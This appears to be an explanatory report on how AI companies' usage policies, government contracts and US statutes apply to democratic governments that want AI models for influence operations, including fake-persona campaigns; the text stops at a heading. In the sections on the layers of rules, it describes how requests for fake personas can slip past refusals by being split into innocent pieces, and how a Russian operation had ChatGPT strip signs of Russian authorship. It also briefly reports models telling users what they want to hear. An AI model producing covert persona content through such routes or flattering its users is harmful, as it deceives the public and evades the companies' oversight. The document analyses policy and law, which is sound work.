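# How AI labs treat democratic governments that want to run influence operations

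## Influence operations and the rules that govern AI customers

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, whether openly or in secret, truthfully or not. Armies, intelligence agencies, political parties, advertisers and activists all run them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbid the public to use their products for deceptive influence operations, and they close the accounts of foreign operators they catch. AI companies also sell to democratic governments, some of whose agencies routinely run influence operations. Whether such an agency can use a commercial model for this work depends on exactly what it asks for and on several sets of rules that sometimes conflict.

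### Terms

The definition above is deliberately broad. Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, reviewed the terms used by governments, industry and the press, found no common vocabulary and argued for a broader definition. Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, use a definition broad enough to include both a polio vaccination drive and the Bush administration's campaign for the invasion of Iraq. Calling something an influence operation therefore doesn't settle whether it is right or wrong, and a company that banned influence operations in this sense would ban most advertising.

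Psychological operations are military messaging to foreign audiences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, the US doctrine of 2014, describes planned operations that convey selected information to foreigners to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately their behaviour. The audience may be hostile, neutral or friendly. When the same soldiers hand out safety information at home after a natural disaster, the Joint Chiefs do not count it as a psychological operation, because the audience is American. In 2010 the US Department of Defense changed the name to "military information support operations", or MISO, partly to escape bad connotations. The department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, restored the old name in *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) and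 kept the substance of the definition. Older statutes still use "MISO", which means the same thing.

Public affairs is a government's open communication with the public, at home and abroad. The Joint Chiefs treat it as separate from influence operations, with its own audiences and policies, and describe its material as factual. But the two can overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, counts speeches and press releases as possible propaganda, because governments issue them to influence people too.

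Covert persuasion hides or falsifies who is behind the message. The Congressional Research Service reserves "covert" for operations that the government would deny sponsoring if they were exposed. Under the 2014 military doctrine, attribution to the US can be "immediate, delayed, or non-attributed". The approved programme for each campaign specifies which, and the Joint Chiefs refer planners to a separate instruction for the details. A leaflet with no name on it also differs from one with a false name, though the reader doesn't know the source in either case.

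Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's definition requires only that the falsehood be intentional, while the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Tactics used in malign information influence* also requires an aim to harm a person, organisation or country. A government customer that plants a false story for what it considers a good end has therefore produced disinformation under the American definition, but could argue that it has not under the Swedish one.

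Disinformation is about what a message says, while covert persuasion is about hiding who sent it, so either can occur without the other. After the invasion of Iraq, the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print stories that American troops had written. This was covert persuasion even where the stories were accurate. Yadav and colleagues propose three tests for a democracy's influence operations: whether the audience can see where the message comes from, how good the information is, and what it urges people to do. An operation must pass all three, so it fails if it hides the source of a true message or openly spreads a false one.

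*Influence War and Ethics* (2024) aims to shift attention away from particular features such as deception about the speaker's identity, though it offers its own considerations only as suggestions. Skerker (2023), of the US Naval Academy, focuses instead on the audience and the purpose. He argues that it is presumptively wrong for liberal states to deceive or manipulate people who have done nothing to make themselves fair targets, whom the ethics of war calls "non-liable".

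OpenAI's threat reports, which publicly describe misuse and banned accounts, follow the concealment test. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) has nearly the same wording, and neither definition depends on which government is the actor.

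### Detecting an operation and running one

The Russian case of August 2026 is a good example of detection. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, whose operators wrote social media posts for the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. The investigators matched the generated posts to live accounts on five platforms. They also found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. One text called a German coalition government by the Slavic word for "traffic light", which suggested machine translation. This work consisted of reading, comparing and tracing, whereas running an operation means producing messages and putting them in front of an audience under a chosen name.

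But the two activities share many steps. One of the operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT for Russian-language summaries of posts on certain Telegram channels, and an analyst trying to expose those channels might make the same request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places such prompts in a "gray zone" because translating a text or building a website may be innocent or abusive, depending on the context.

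In the US armed forces, analysis is also an early part of conducting an influence operation. The Joint Chiefs divide a psychological operation into seven phases, and the second is studying the target audience, before anyone drafts a message. Major Austin Coombs, a US Army psychological operations officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends using AI through most of this process, to find trends and sentiment in large bodies of data, write persuasive content at scale, and simulate an audience's reaction before release. His case rests largely on the need to counter Russian and Chinese campaigns, so he is proposing an offensive tool for a defensive purpose. A contract that allowed only "analysis of foreign audiences" would still permit much of the preparation for a psychological operation.

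### Five sample tasks

Words like "propaganda" are too general to show the differences that matter to a lawyer or a model, so it helps to test each rule against a fixed set of requests.

1. **Analyse a foreign state's propaganda.** An agency gives the model a year of broadcasts and posts and asks for the themes, the intended audiences and the likely authors.
2. **Draft a signed broadcast to a foreign public.** The text explains a policy and names the government that issues it.
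3. **Write true surrender messages for enemy soldiers.** The messages tell them how to give themselves up and how their captors will treat them, and the promises are genuine.
4. **Run invented personas that argue a government's line abroad.** The model writes posts and replies for local citizens who do not exist.
5. **Sway a government's own voters while hiding the source.** The methods may be those of task 4, but the audience is the electorate to which the government answers.

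Task 1 is detection, unless its findings are used for one of the other tasks. Task 2 resembles public affairs, although a psychological operations unit may well carry it out.

Task 3 is ordinary military work. The Joint Chiefs list encouraging surrender and desertion among the tasks for the opening of combat, and point out that such messages can reduce casualties on both sides. These messages can be true without identifying their sender. In Afghanistan, an American task force broadcast into the insurgents' own radio networks, and the local police reported that six Taliban had surrendered, with 25 more expected, after hearing messages "from an unknown origin" that told them to stop fighting. One police report in a military manual is thin evidence that the broadcasts caused the surrenders. The broadcast would fail Yadav and colleagues' test on its hidden origin alone. Skerker's presumption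 would presumably not apply, since armed fighters are the standard example of people who are liable.

Task 4 is covert persuasion because its personas are fake, even if everything they write is true. Its audience is mostly civilian, so Skerker's presumption applies to it too. Task 5 targets a domestic audience, so it falls outside the Pentagon's definition of psychological operations, which covers only foreign audiences. American law also treats domestic and foreign audiences differently.

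### Four layers of rules

The public layer of rules is the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids fake personas and concealed sponsorship, which rules out tasks 4 and 5 for ordinary customers. The policy also allows Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if the company judges the contract and safeguards adequate.

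The contract therefore determines whether the public policy binds an agency, and which version applies. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, for example, are strict. The agency must follow the usage policy and answer reasonable questions about how it uses the service. If Anthropic revises the policy during an order, the revision generally doesn't apply until the order ends or the agency buys more. An agency that wants further rights has to negotiate a written addendum. Here, a government addendum means terms that change the usage policy for one government customer.

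A contract at the other end lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains a clause of this type, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" within stated limits. OpenAI lists three red lines for this work, against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but none against influence operations.

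Refusals can block a soldier's request to a model, which policies and contracts cannot do by themselves. Refusals come from the model's training or from classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. They match the written rules only roughly, and Anthropic warns users that a block does not necessarily mean they have broken its policy. OpenAI states that it keeps full control of these safeguards in its Pentagon deployment and will not supply models without safety training. It also says that other labs have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies, but OpenAI competes with those labs and does not name them.

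Monitoring comes last, after the model has produced its output. If Anthropic suspects a customer of a violation, it may warn the customer, slow the account down, or suspend or end its access. The labs publish some of this work in threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes four cases of covert influence, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes an actor, apparently tied to Russian state espionage, who attacked Ukrainian and European government targets.

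Even a proven violation by a government customer may not be resolved quickly. The reseller terms let Anthropic suspend or terminate an agency's access for a breach, as far as the law on contract disputes allows, but they also require it to keep performing the contract while a claim is pending. It is unclear how these two clauses would work together in a dispute.

### Task 4 under three customers

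If an operator with an ordinary account asks for invented personas, the request violates the usage policy. The refusal layer may still let it through, because a single request for a friendly comment under an article looks like marketing. The Russian operators got their posts this way, and even told ChatGPT to remove signs that the writers were Russian, but monitoring caught them afterwards.

The ban on personas contractually binds a civilian US agency that buys on Anthropic's standard terms without an addendum. The technical layer may still permit what these written layers prohibit if the agency asks the model for the posts one at a time, because the text of one reply doesn't show that fifty others will go out under fifty names.

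The positions can reverse when the customer is a military unit on an any-lawful-use contract. For a lawful and properly approved operation, the unit might request forty fictional residents of a foreign city, with biographies and quarrels among themselves, who all come to accept the American view of a port agreement. The contract permits this, but the model may still decline because the company trained it with the general public in mind. The unit can then break the request into innocent-looking pieces, turn to another supplier, or ask the company to loosen the safeguards. Under its published terms, OpenAI could refuse to loosen them, since it keeps control of its safeguards, or agree without crossing any of its three red lines. It has not published how its classifiers in the Pentagon deployment treat persona work, so outsiders can only infer which it would do.

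### Which documents are public

The usage policies, the threat reports, Anthropic's reseller terms and the 2014 doctrine are public. Only part of the Pentagon agreement is. On 28 February 2026, OpenAI released the clauses it considered relevant, with its own commentary, and on 2 March it released two more clauses on surveillance. The commentary is OpenAI's interpretation of the contract and is not binding.

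The rest of that agreement and the exact settings of the safeguards remain unpublished. Anthropic says it may tailor contracts for governments, but its policy includes none of their terms. Outsiders see little or nothing of what users ask on a classified network, a closed government system for secret material. OpenAI says its classifiers let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It also says cleared staff will be "in the loop", but that phrase doesn't specify how much of the traffic they can read.

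The Joint Chiefs require military units to protect the plans and messages of a psychological operation until it begins, and government contracts for such work go through a security review before release to avoid revealing operations. The absence of influence work from a published contract excerpt is therefore weak evidence that the customer does none.

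## What the US military wants from AI, and what US law allows

The Pentagon discloses little about influence work in its contracts, but more in its requests to industry. The most detailed public request comes from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the armed forces' special operations units. Since 2018, SOCOM has also been responsible for fielding the Pentagon's psychological operations capability worldwide.

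### The Special Operations Command request

The Intercept's news report *Pentagon Document* made the request public in August 2025. It describes a list of technology that SOCOM hoped to buy within the next five to seven years, including cameras, sensors and directed energy weapons. In the part on psychological operations, SOCOM asks for "multi-LLM agent systems with specialized roles" to increase the scale of its influence operations. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. In an agent system, they carry out a series of steps with little human instruction, and several can divide the work. For example, one might collect posts while another writes the replies.

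SOCOM says online debate moves too fast for military staff to engage an audience adequately, and that a purpose-built program would let it "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". The program would scrape the internet, analyse the situation and respond with messages that suit the operation's objectives. It would answer individual posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material for friendly voices to cite.

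"Suppress" could mean drowning an argument out or getting it taken down. The first reading seems likelier because the word appears between mentions of answering posts and producing source material. SOCOM also wants the program to be able to "access profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to counter or discredit its messages, and to use what it finds to write a message aimed at that person or group. Anyone can read a public profile, but access to a critic's "systems" sounds like hacking.

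SOCOM also wants to rehearse campaigns on simulated individuals and groups, and it hopes for models of entire societies that planners could use to test different scenarios. The list again includes offensive deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of people), a request The Intercept first reported in 2023.

Part of this is task 1, the analysis of foreign propaganda. The automated replies could be task 2 or task 4, depending on whose name they are posted under, which is unclear from the passages that The Intercept quotes. An openly American military account could reply to many critics but would probably persuade few of them, and the deepfake request shows that SOCOM is willing to consider deception.

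The document is a wish list, so it is good evidence of what SOCOM wanted in 2025 but not that anyone has built the system. A SOCOM spokesman, Dan Lessard, confirmed to The Intercept that the command was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that Pentagon rules require human oversight and decision-making for all of them, and that SOCOM's online operations comply with US law and do not target the American public. Human decision-making is hard to reconcile with influence in real time. Lessard's statement is compatible with an officer approving every reply, which would lose most of the speed, or approving only the campaign's aims, which would leave the individual messages to the software.

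### The search for better tools

SOCOM wanted AI for this purpose before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 its commander, General Richard Clarke, told an industry conference that the command would need AI and machine learning tools "specifically for information operations", The Cipher Brief reported. He said commanders in Afghanistan were already spending 60 percent of their time on the information side of the war. By then SOCOM had created a Joint MISO WebOps Center, staffed with linguists and regional experts, which it planned to bring to full capacity by the end of fiscal 2025. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman was advertising for people with knowledge of China, the Korean Peninsula, Venezuela, Russia or Iran to work in the centre's social media analysis cells. So the organisation that would use the kind of system on the 2025 list has existed for years, and its output has depended on how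 many linguists and regional experts it could hire.

Other commands routinely do similar work. US Space Command describes its psychological operations as mostly internet, print and face-to-face communication, with audiences in South and Southeast Asia, South America and parts of Europe. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, reports "persistent" information operations in more than a dozen countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025). General Bryan Fenton, then head of SOCOM, told lawmakers in 2025 that the national security apparatus as a whole deserved an "F" for its information operations, according to the same article.

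The research organisation RAND studied how the Pentagon might buy generative AI for influence activities. The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) reports that a Pentagon office for irregular warfare technology commissioned the study. RAND interviewed 18 experts from the Pentagon, industry and government research bodies, according to a summary by UNDEF, Argentina's defence university. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) concludes that the Pentagon needs to equip its influence staff with generative AI but has neither invested substantially nor coordinated its efforts. It recommends overseeing the purchases from the top of the department.

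RAND sees more modest uses for generative AI than SOCOM does. Its key findings emphasise analysis, planning and the assessment of results, which is largely staff work that supports the messaging, and they describe the technology as a tool and "not the answer". The study also mentions legal and political obstacles that a better model would not remove, namely "increasing scrutiny" of the Pentagon over effects on US citizens and the collection of publicly available information.

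Whether automated persuasion works is uncertain. The Intercept cites a 2024 experiment in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which text from language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real foreign propaganda. But persuasive text also has to reach readers. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of Twitter and Facebook accounts that US Central Command, the military's headquarters for the Middle East, had been running in secret. The network pushed bogus news articles and never gained much of an audience. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that AI tends to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", partly because a model's answers about an unfamiliar country are likely to be what its users want to hear. He was judging the systems of 2025, and his criticism may apply less to better models, though better models alone would not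 solve the problem of finding an audience.

There is little public evidence of a fielded system. In October 2026, SOCOM awarded Smack Technologies an agreement for an AI prototype to support "joint military campaigning" (DefenseScoop, *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*, 2026). A military campaign can include influence work, but the phrase is too broad to show that this one does. A month earlier, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. A low refusal rate would make persona work easier, but armed forces have many other reasons to want one, since a cautious model may also refuse ordinary questions about weapons.

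### The campaign against China's vaccine

The Pentagon has run a campaign like task 4 without language models. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, the US military began a secret effort to discredit Chinese medical aid in the Philippines, and it continued for months under President Biden. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), the military used fake accounts impersonating Filipinos to disparage Chinese face masks and test kits, and then the Sinovac vaccine, the first to become available in the country. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, though this count does not measure how many people the posts persuaded.

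The military ran the campaign from its psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, over strong objections from senior US diplomats in Southeast Asia, according to an extract from the investigation published by Transform Defence. The Intercept reports that General Jonathan Braga, who then led special operations in the Pacific, had pressed Washington to "fight back" in the information space. Reuters describes the motive as payback for China's attempts to blame the United States for the pandemic. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer involved told Reuters. The officer said the team had not been considering public health.

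Some of the posts called the vaccine "fake", while the World Health Organization described it as safe and effective. The operation fails all three of Yadav and colleagues' tests because it hid its source, spread bad information and urged people to distrust a vaccine during a pandemic. Skerker's presumption also applies, since the operation targeted civilians in a country allied with the United States. Health experts told Reuters that the campaign was indefensible and had endangered innocent lives.

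The case is useful to AI companies mainly as a precedent. A democracy's armed forces used fake citizens to influence the public in a friendly country, and officials continued despite objections inside their own government. Human operators ran at least 300 accounts, and a system like the one SOCOM described in 2025 would make it practical to run many more.

### Authority to operate in secret

The main statute is section 1631 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019, shortly before the Philippines campaign. In this section, now a note under the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, Congress affirms that the secretary of defense may conduct military operations "in the information environment", including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. The Department of Defense's policy directive *Information Operations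 (IO)* (2013) defines that environment as all the people, organisations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information. In practice this includes all of social media.

Congress also made clear that properly authorised operations may take place short of hostilities and away from any fighting, and it listed "influence" as one of their purposes. But Congress specified that the section neither expands nor limits the secretary's powers and authorises no specific operation. The section confirms a power that Congress believed the secretary already had, and each operation still needs its own approval.

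Section 1631's larger effect is on the law governing covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends to keep its own role hidden. Using an invented Filipino to criticise a Chinese vaccine on Washington's behalf seems to fit that definition exactly. Before any covert action, the president must sign a finding that it is necessary for identifiable foreign policy goals and important to national security. Normally the president must also report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the action starts. However, the definition excludes "traditional" military activities, and in section 1631 Congress declared that clandestine military operations in the information environment count as traditional.

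In *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, written while the bill was still pending, the law professor Robert Chesney (2019) explains that "clandestine" used to describe an operation that nobody was supposed to notice, while "covert" described one that people might notice but whose sponsor could deny involvement. Fake accounts are covert in this older sense, because they are useless unless people see them. Congress nevertheless defined "clandestine" broadly enough to include deniable military operations, which freed them from the covert action rules. Chesney thought the word was badly chosen. He also thought that without the new clause there would have been serious doubt whether influence operations unconnected with any expected fighting could count as traditional military activity.

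The same set of fake accounts therefore needs a presidential finding if the CIA runs it, but may need only the defense secretary's authorisation if the military does. If the military runs the accounts, they must also be part of an approved military operation plan, defend against attacks or malicious influence, support hostilities, or support military operations short of hostilities. These categories are broad but have some limits. A fake-account campaign for a port agreement would fit if the US Navy needed the port. The military would have trouble fitting the campaign into any category if the agreement were purely commercial and no hostile state were campaigning against it.

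Oversight also differs: the intelligence committees oversee covert action, while the committees that handle defence policy and spending receive quarterly briefings on clandestine information operations under section 1631. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* describes how Congress has used these statutory definitions to decide which committees supervise which activities. Chesney said the lack of any faster notice under section 1631 was probably a mistake. Three years after that section, Congress added a faster requirement for psychological operations in section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Pentagon must now notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of executing a new plan or changing the scope of an existing one, and must describe the objectives, target audience, methods and cost. This notice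 can still arrive after the first posts are online, whereas a covert action finding normally reaches Congress before the operation begins.

The 2013 Pentagon directive makes the undersecretary for policy responsible for approving every regional command's psychological operations programme, except in declared war. The law also calls for coordination with the State Department but does not require its consent, so the diplomats who objected to the Philippines campaign had no veto under these provisions.

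None of these texts requires a message to be true. They regulate who approves an operation, who is told about it and which audience it may address. The Department of Defense's main instruction on the subject, *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), may set stricter standards, but it is a controlled document, and the public register lists only its title and date. When the Department of War restored the name "psychological operations" in December 2025, it ordered a revision of this instruction and aimed to complete the change by the end of fiscal 2026.

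### The bars on influencing Americans

Four statutes restrict government influence on the American public, and they bind different agencies.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it bars |
|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3093(f) | Any agency that conducts covert action | Covert action intended to influence US political processes, public opinion, policies or media |
| 10 U.S.C. 398(c) | The Pentagon | Clandestine psychological operations designed to influence US politics or policies, the opinions of US persons, or US media made for them |
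| 10 U.S.C. 2241a | The Pentagon | Spending on publicity or propaganda within the United States, unless a law specifically authorises it |
| 22 U.S.C. 1461-1a | The State Department and the US Agency for Global Media | Spending on foreign information programmes to influence public opinion in the United States |

The first of these is the best known, but it has had little bearing on the armed forces since 2019, because it applies only to "covert action" and Congress moved clandestine military information operations out of that category. On a plain reading, this left a gap. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, in force since 2009, filled part of it, but it applies only to propaganda "within the United States" and does not define "propaganda". In the 2013 directive, the Pentagon also says it will not direct information operations at American audiences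 or intend to manipulate them, but it can rewrite that directive. Congress closed the gap in December 2022 with section 398(c).

The fourth provision belongs to the law usually called the Smith-Mundt Act, after the 1948 statute on foreign information programmes. Its current text in the U.S. Code covers the State Department and the broadcasting agency "and no other department or agency", so it does not restrict the Pentagon, although people often cite it as a general ban on government propaganda at home. Until 2013, the government generally could not distribute its foreign programming inside the country. A change that year lifted this ban but kept the one on using the two agencies' funds to influence Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* describes the proposal behind the change.

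### The five tasks under US law

Task 1, the analysis of foreign propaganda, is lawful for all of these agencies. The covert action statute excludes work whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, and none of the bans on domestic influence covers reading propaganda. But a year of foreign posts will include replies from Americans, and collecting those replies is subject to separate privacy and surveillance rules. Those rules are probably part of the scrutiny that RAND mentions.

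Task 2, a signed broadcast to a foreign public, is also lawful. The State Department does this routinely, and a military unit may do it as part of an approved programme. The department and the military increasingly work together. In March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to partner with military psychological operations units against anti-American propaganda, according to a cable described in Satter's *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* (2026). Lawfare's *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (2026) lists elevating local voices sympathetic to American interests as one of the cable's aims. This falls somewhere between tasks 2 and 4, because the speakers are real but their audience may not know who is promoting them. Joint work also involves two legal regimes, since Smith-Mundt covers the diplomats'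 funds and Title 10 covers the soldiers'.

Surrender messages to enemy soldiers (task 3) are the easiest case for the military. They support hostilities, which is one of the four purposes in section 1631, and the military may lawfully send them unsigned.

The Pentagon can lawfully carry out task 4, the invented personas, if the president or the secretary of defense authorises the operation, it serves one of the four purposes and its audience is foreign. A contract whose only limit is the law would therefore let a military customer run persona campaigns. The CIA could run the same campaign with a presidential finding. The State Department would presumably need a finding too, unless its lawyers could show that posing as citizens is a traditional diplomatic activity. A campaign that US law allows might still break the law of the country where its audience lives, and it would very likely break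 the rules of the platforms it used.

Section 398(c) bars the Pentagon from secretly swaying the government's own voters (task 5), and the 2009 propaganda ban probably does too. The State Department may not spend its foreign information money on this. The covert action statute defines covert action as influence on conditions abroad, so its ban on influencing Americans applies most clearly to a foreign operation with a domestic purpose, such as planting a story overseas for the American press to repeat. A purely domestic campaign would fall outside the definition, and a president could not use a finding to authorise it. Other civilian agencies are bound mainly by the limits on publicity and propaganda that Congress attaches to its annual spending acts. None of these provisions restricts a political party or a candidate's campaign that spends its own money.

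### Americans in a foreign audience

A post written for readers in Manila is also visible in Chicago. Congress has dealt with this mostly by barring operations "designed" or "intended" to influence Americans, so a message meant for Filipinos doesn't become unlawful because an American happens to read it. Smith-Mundt explicitly allows the State Department to communicate abroad even where Americans will probably be exposed to the material. Guidelines from USAGM (2019), the agency responsible for Voice of America, similarly allowed it to publish its journalists' work online for foreigners but not to try to build an audience in the US. For the military, the law on the information operations adviser requires a "rigorous" process to reduce the risk that Americans see material meant only for foreigners, but the process need not eliminate that risk.

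This approach works fairly well for a radio broadcast in Pashto. It is less clear how it applies to an English-language campaign on X when planners know that a large share of readers will be American. The planners could truthfully say that they wanted only the foreign readers, and Section 398 does not specify whether an effect they foresee but do not want can count as part of the design.

The two Pentagon bans also differ in scope. The 2009 ban covers propaganda inside the United States, while section 398(c) protects the opinions of "United States persons". Section 398 does not define that term, but section 1631 takes its definition from surveillance law, where it includes citizens and permanent residents. If the same meaning applies, section 398(c) protects an American living in Manila.

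SOCOM wants to single out its critics, but the people who expose American influence operations are often American reporters and researchers. If an operation is clandestine, section 398(c) forbids messages written to change their minds, because such messages are designed to influence the opinions of US persons. A human operator could check who a critic is before replying, but software that answers thousands of accounts would have to guess, often from a pseudonym and a few posts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, warned in The Intercept's report that outsiders can compromise agent systems and make them produce material their operators never intended. If that material reached Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it had not designed the material to influence them.

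SOCOM's source material raises a similar problem, because an article written to support friendly arguments abroad may end up in an American newspaper. Section 398(c) bars clandestine operations designed to influence US media, but not those whose products American journalists happen to pick up. Only the planning documents would show whether an operation was designed to influence US media, and outsiders are unlikely to see them.

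Automation also complicates the notices to Congress. The Pentagon has to describe each plan's target audience and report any change in scope within 48 hours. If every hour a system chooses new people to reply to, each choice might count as a change in scope, or a description as broad as "critics of US policy in the region" might cover them all. Section 398 does not define "scope", so the answer depends largely on how broadly the Pentagon words its plans and how closely the committees read them.

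## OpenAI's usage policy

US law lets the Pentagon run invented personas abroad once it has the right approvals, so a company that objects to such work has to forbid it in its own rules. OpenAI's rules have become less explicit. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024 and listed disinformation by name until October 2025. The text in force since 20 November 2026 has no such ban, does not list disinformation, and does not mention influence operations.

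### The ban on "military and warfare"

In its first years, OpenAI closely controlled what customers could build. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators, which are among the simplest tools for filling a social network with posts. OpenAI also required developers to register their applications until late 2022, when it dropped the requirement and relied on monitoring to find violations.

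The policy later banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Independent. This appeared to exclude everything an army does in war, including psychological operations. But because the ban was about physical harm, OpenAI could have argued that it was never meant to cover activities such as dropping leaflets.

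On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy. It still listed weapons development as an example under a narrower rule against using its products to "harm yourself or others". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made the deletion public two days later.

In its changelog, OpenAI presented the change as an edit that made the policy clearer and more specific to each service. The Decoder reported that Niko Felix, a spokesman, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but would not comment on whether the ban on harming others excluded military use in general. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, wrote that OpenAI had sorted its prohibitions into three lists and rephrased the existing ones. That is accurate for most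 of the document, but OpenAI also removed the general ban on military use.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, expected the narrower restriction to open up the defence market, and two years later OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Most psychological operations injure nobody directly, so after the deletion, the main obstacle to a military unit using OpenAI's models for them was the company's rules on deception.

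### Disinformation and campaigning before October 2025

In the January 2024 version of its usage policy, OpenAI told developers not to intentionally deceive or mislead people, including through disinformation, misinformation or false online engagement such as fake comments. It also barred them from impersonating a person or organisation without consent or a legal right. Two separate rules covered political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups, and attempts to discourage voting.

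Task 4 consists largely of fake comments, so a developer who wanted to run invented personas could have had little doubt that the policy prohibited them. The impersonation rule was looser, because a government might have claimed that its authority to run a covert operation gave it a legal right to pose as someone else. However, authority under American law is a weak basis for using the name of a real person in Manila.

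### The rewrite of October 2025

OpenAI then replaced its separate lists with a single set of rules for all its products, effective 29 October 2025. It had posted the new text, *Usage policies* (2025), by 3 October. The new version covers deception much more briefly. OpenAI forbids customers to "manipulate or deceive people" and gives a few examples, including "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities".

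The list no longer includes disinformation, misinformation or false engagement. The replacement is broader in one respect, because "deceit" can cover a lie about who is speaking as well as a lie about the facts, such as a true message from an invented citizen. It is less clear whether it covers an unsigned message, like the radio broadcasts to the Taliban, whose listeners did not know the source but heard no false claim about it.

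The 2025 text also required OpenAI's "review and approval" for national security or intelligence purposes. As written, an agency with approval still had to obey the ban on deceit, unless its contract provided otherwise.

### The text in force since November 2026

OpenAI posted the current version of its usage policy on 21 October 2026, a month before it took effect, and left the clauses on deception and elections unchanged. The policy does not use the terms "propaganda", "disinformation" or "persona", and it covers influence operations only through general wording. Some third-party trackers that suggest otherwise are poor evidence of what the policy says. ConductAtlas's entry refers to prohibited disinformation, but ConductAtlas acknowledges that it could not extract the text and inferred the provision. OpenAI evidently considers the general wording sufficient for the public, since it bans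 accounts for covert influence operations.

Other clauses restrict some of the techniques used in influence operations. Customers may not use a person's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic, which rules out most deepfakes of foreign politicians. They may not profile individuals from private or sensitive information without authorisation, or classify people by their social behaviour. The software on SOCOM's wish list, which would study a critic's profile and then write them a message, would very likely break these rules.

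The most important changes concern governments. OpenAI extended the approval requirement to law enforcement and added a section on "OpenAI-approved use", under which it may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". OpenAI considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards, and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception may require written terms, and it applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. The only example OpenAI gives is national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

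Governments have no standing exemption, but any government can now request an exception under a written procedure. OpenAI does not list the restrictions it is willing to lift, though it does name some that it will not. Every customer must preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, and none may use the models for mass domestic surveillance or to evade the law, oversight or accountability. The ban on deceiving people is not among these fixed limits. The policy does not commit OpenAI to publishing the exceptions it grants.

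OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing customer agreements continue to apply. These would include any in the Pentagon agreement of February 2026.

The policy also restricts automation in national security, but this clause has little to do with persuasion. In 2025 it covered high-stakes "decisions" made without human review. It now covers "actions", by which OpenAI means any step with serious consequences for someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, for example. The areas listed include national security, intelligence and law enforcement. An automated detention order clearly falls under this clause, but a social media post usually has no such consequences for the person who reads it. Some messages do, such as one that tells soldiers which road to take in order to surrender, or one that tells people to avoid a vaccine.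 Even then, the clause requires only human review, so an officer could satisfy it by reading each message before release.

### How OpenAI decides on approvals

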